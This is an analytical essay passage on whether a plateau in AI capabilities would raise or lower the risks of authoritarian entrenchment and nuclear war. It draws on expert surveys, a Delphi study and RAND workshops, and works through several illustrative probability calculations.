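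Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. COVID is good evidence that a shock can travel fast, but world output passed its 2019 level in 2021, so it is poor evidence that the damage lasts.

Her scenario requires AI that can do far more of people's work than today's can, so it doesn't apply if AI stops improving. The general idea doesn't depend on better AI. A government that adds one database, then one emergency law, then a ban on masks may never take a step large enough to provoke an uprising. Each step would be reversible by itself, so this is a better argument for entrenchment than for lock-in.

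### Barriers that would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask what would have to go wrong at each step between a failure and a permanent outcome. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can't reverse, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. The loss of influence could happen without a disaster, if people handed over decisions gradually until they had no way to take them back. Their accounting therefore has two parts:

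Chance of a permanent outcome = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent outcome) + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe

A nuclear war belongs in the first part, and a regime that slowly becomes impossible to remove belongs in the second. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 2%, and the survivors then have a 5% chance of ending up in a permanent outcome. The first part is 0.1%. If the chance of slow lock-in is 0.2%, it adds twice as much to the total, although the nuclear catastrophe is ten times as likely.

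These figures are invented, and the paper gives none of its own. It separates mechanisms that researchers have observed from plausible extensions of them, and both from existential outcomes. The observed mechanisms include language models that use software tools and failures that spread through linked infrastructure. Whether people would ever recover remains a matter of judgement, because a society that hasn't recovered after fifty years might still do so later.

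The paper makes more cautious claims about present systems than its title suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that specialised AI can create serious risks if people use it widely and let it influence important decisions, but that this doesn't demonstrate that current or moderately capable systems can produce an existential outcome. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count as existential if humanity recovered, so their caution is no reassurance about catastrophes of that size.

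They also propose smaller measurements, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time and how often their intervention then works. An army could measure both by including false alarms in its exercises.

### What surveys asked

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to estimate the probability of five scenarios and "other". One scenario was a war, made worse by AI, in which people deliberately used nuclear or other weapons. Another was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

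The survey's percentages are shares of an unknown total. Suppose the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. The median respondent gave half of that total to three scenarios about powerful misaligned AI and about 12% of it to war, which makes the chance of catastrophe from war about 1.2%. If a plateau removed the misaligned AI scenarios and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 5%, and war's share would double to about 24% even though war had become no more likely.

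The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Many of their organisations exist because of worries about AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who share those worries.

Clarke and colleagues did not ask these researchers about a plateau, but their definition of a catastrophe included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. When a reader pointed out that this would count a nuclear war that better AI could have prevented, they replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear. By this definition, a plateau could itself count as a cause of catastrophe.

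*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger panel's probability estimates for the five years to 2030. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. Assuming practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

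In those figures, a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as authoritarian lock-in. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion, above the financial threshold, so an expert could expect a catastrophe from cyberattacks without expecting anything like a nuclear war. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The weapons category also combines malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so it gives no separate probability of nuclear war. The study's two scenarios differ in the safeguards people adopt and don't specify how much AI improves.

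AI Impacts' 2023 survey assumed continued progress, asking AI researchers for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. A minority of very high estimates raised the mean. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't make clear what the AI could do or when it would exist. This makes the results hard to apply to a plateau, because a respondent who fears superintelligence and one who fears drones could both answer 5%, though a plateau would affect their estimates very differently.

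*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lower concern, but people who already worry are also more likely to read safety research.

The RAND workshops on deterrence relied on face-to-face discussion instead. This helps bring out mechanisms, because a missile expert can correct someone who knows only software. But the workshops produced no probabilities, and people in a face-to-face discussion may defer to the most senior person there, which the anonymity of a Delphi study helps prevent. The disagreement about tracking an enemy's forces suggests that the make-up of a group also affected its conclusions.

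Of these exercises, RAND's came closest to addressing a plateau, because Geist and Lohn also considered a complete stall and a plateau after considerable progress. None of the surveys' probabilities are conditional on AI no longer improving.

### The premises one by one

Without such estimates, one can still split each route into premises and ask what each premise requires. Here is the list for concentrated power.

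| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police can identify opponents cheaply | Holds now in China, needs more deployment elsewhere | Face matching and phone tracking already work |
| Identifying opponents prevents some protests | Holds now, to a modest degree | Facial recognition weakened unrest in Chinese prefectures |
| Fewer protests make a regime last much longer | Unproven | Coups, money and succession matter too |
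| A ruler can use force with far fewer people | Needs more deployment for killing, better AI and robots for arrests | Drones cannot search flats or guard prisoners |
| A ruler no longer depends on anyone's loyalty | Needs better AI | People still operate the machines and run the ministries |
| An institution keeps the same aims for centuries | Needs better AI | Today's models cannot replace the officials who would carry out their rulings |

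The list for nuclear war looks different.

| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives leaders false reports or bad advice | Holds now | AI-generated intelligence reportedly misled American officials about a Chinese cargo ship |
| Cheap weapons can damage nuclear forces | Holds now | Ukraine's drones destroyed Russian bombers |
| A state fears losing its ability to retaliate | Holds now for some states, grows with deployment | Suspicion can be enough |
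| An attacker can destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once | Needs better AI | It also needs better sensors and weapons close by |
| A machine launches nuclear weapons without a human decision | Needs deployment only | A government would have to choose to build it |
| A crisis grows into a large nuclear exchange | Not settled by AI | Leaders and existing arsenals decide this |

Authoritarian lock-in can happen only if every premise in its list holds, but nuclear war can start in several ways. Even if no country can destroy an enemy's whole arsenal, a false report, a frightened leader or an attack on a radar could still start a war. Better AI would add another way for one to start, but the others exist already.

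The least certain premises on both routes are about human behaviour. Nobody knows how much longer a regime lasts when it faces fewer protests, or how often a crisis that kills soldiers ends in a nuclear exchange, and a plateau in AI capabilities would not resolve either question.

### Why a plateau might lower the risk

If AI stopped improving, armies and governments would have more time to develop countermeasures. They might add checks on automated reports, hide their launchers better and agree on how to treat a lost drone. Suppose existing AI adds a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, or about 9.5% over 50 years. If armies and governments spent the first ten years learning how the tools fail, then cut the yearly risk to a tenth of that level, the 50-year total would be under 3%.

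However, not everyone can use time to develop countermeasures. Ukraine can hang nets over its roads and build interceptor drones, but an illegal opposition party can't test its disguises against the police's cameras. Countermeasures may therefore reduce the danger of war more than the danger of entrenchment.

A plateau would also remove one reason to start a war early. Suppose a government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only 30% in five years, when its rival will have better AI. If it believes that war is coming anyway, it has a strong reason to attack now. If AI stops improving, the government's chances may stay near 60%, so it can wait. But it will only see it that way if it believes the plateau will last, and a few quiet months like the summer of 2026 would be poor evidence of that.

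If AI stopped improving, rivals could catch up. A small group that wanted to seize power would be less likely to have tools that nobody else had, and a weaker state could buy the early-warning software that a stronger one already uses. Catching up helps most when the technology protects weapons or improves warnings. It may do harm when the technology helps find the other side's missiles, because two states that can track each other's launchers equally well each have more reason to fear a first strike than if neither could.

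### Why a plateau might not lower it

If AI stopped improving, factories would keep working, and Ukraine's drone makers don't need a better model to raise their output. Many governments have yet to buy the surveillance systems that China's police already use. For both authoritarian entrenchment and military instability, some premises of the argument need only more deployment, and could keep getting stronger as long as buyers had money.

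AI tools could also keep getting cheaper, though perhaps more slowly than before, because chip makers could still cut costs and engineers could fit existing programs onto smaller computers. Falling prices help poor governments most, and some of these have weak courts and few experts who could notice the software's mistakes.

The people defending against these tools would also have to do without better AI. If AI stopped improving, software would stay as bad as it is now at telling a school from a barracks, even if armies used it on more targets. Better AI might also have detected forged videos, filtered out false missile alarms or helped dissidents hide. But it might have helped attackers and secret police even more. Which side gains more from better AI probably varies by task, so a plateau can't be good or bad for defence in general.

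Organisations take years to learn how to use the technology they buy. A police force may own cameras for a long time before it connects them to phone records and trains officers to act on the results. Some effects of today's AI would therefore appear only after AI had stopped improving. Safeguards also take years to put in place, and organisations are often slower to buy them because nobody is punished for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

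### Why the two routes' probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Entrenchment and nuclear war share causes. Rivalry between the United States and China pushes both governments to buy military AI and gives them a reason to treat critics at home as a threat. Similar software can identify militants in Gaza and organisers in a police state. A ruler who has silenced his critics may start a war because of false information, as Farrell and his co-authors argue Putin did in Ukraine. War, in turn, gives governments an excuse for emergency powers.

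Suppose each route has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster. If the two disasters were independent, the chance of both would be 1%, and the chance of at least one would be 19%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance of intense rivalry between the great powers, and that each disaster has a 31% chance with that rivalry and a 3% chance without it. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both rises to about 2.5%, and the chance of at least one falls to about 17.5%. This calculation includes rivalry as the only shared cause, and others would change the figures further.

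The Delphi panel's results have the same problem. Even with practical safeguards, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single risk. The panel rated each risk separately, so readers can't tell from its figures which case is closer to the truth.

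Safeguards can fail together too. If three officers check a missile alarm against the same satellite data, they offer much less protection than three independent checks would. The probabilities of the steps in one route can be multiplied only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the chance that a war turns nuclear must be estimated for the kind of war that AI would start, which may differ from the average war.

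One risk can also reduce the other. Losing a war can end a regime, as it ended Hitler's, and a ruler who feels secure at home may have less need of an enemy abroad. Any estimate of one risk therefore has to include an assumption about the other. For example, a forecaster who thinks a plateau would calm the rivalry between the United States and China should lower both estimates.
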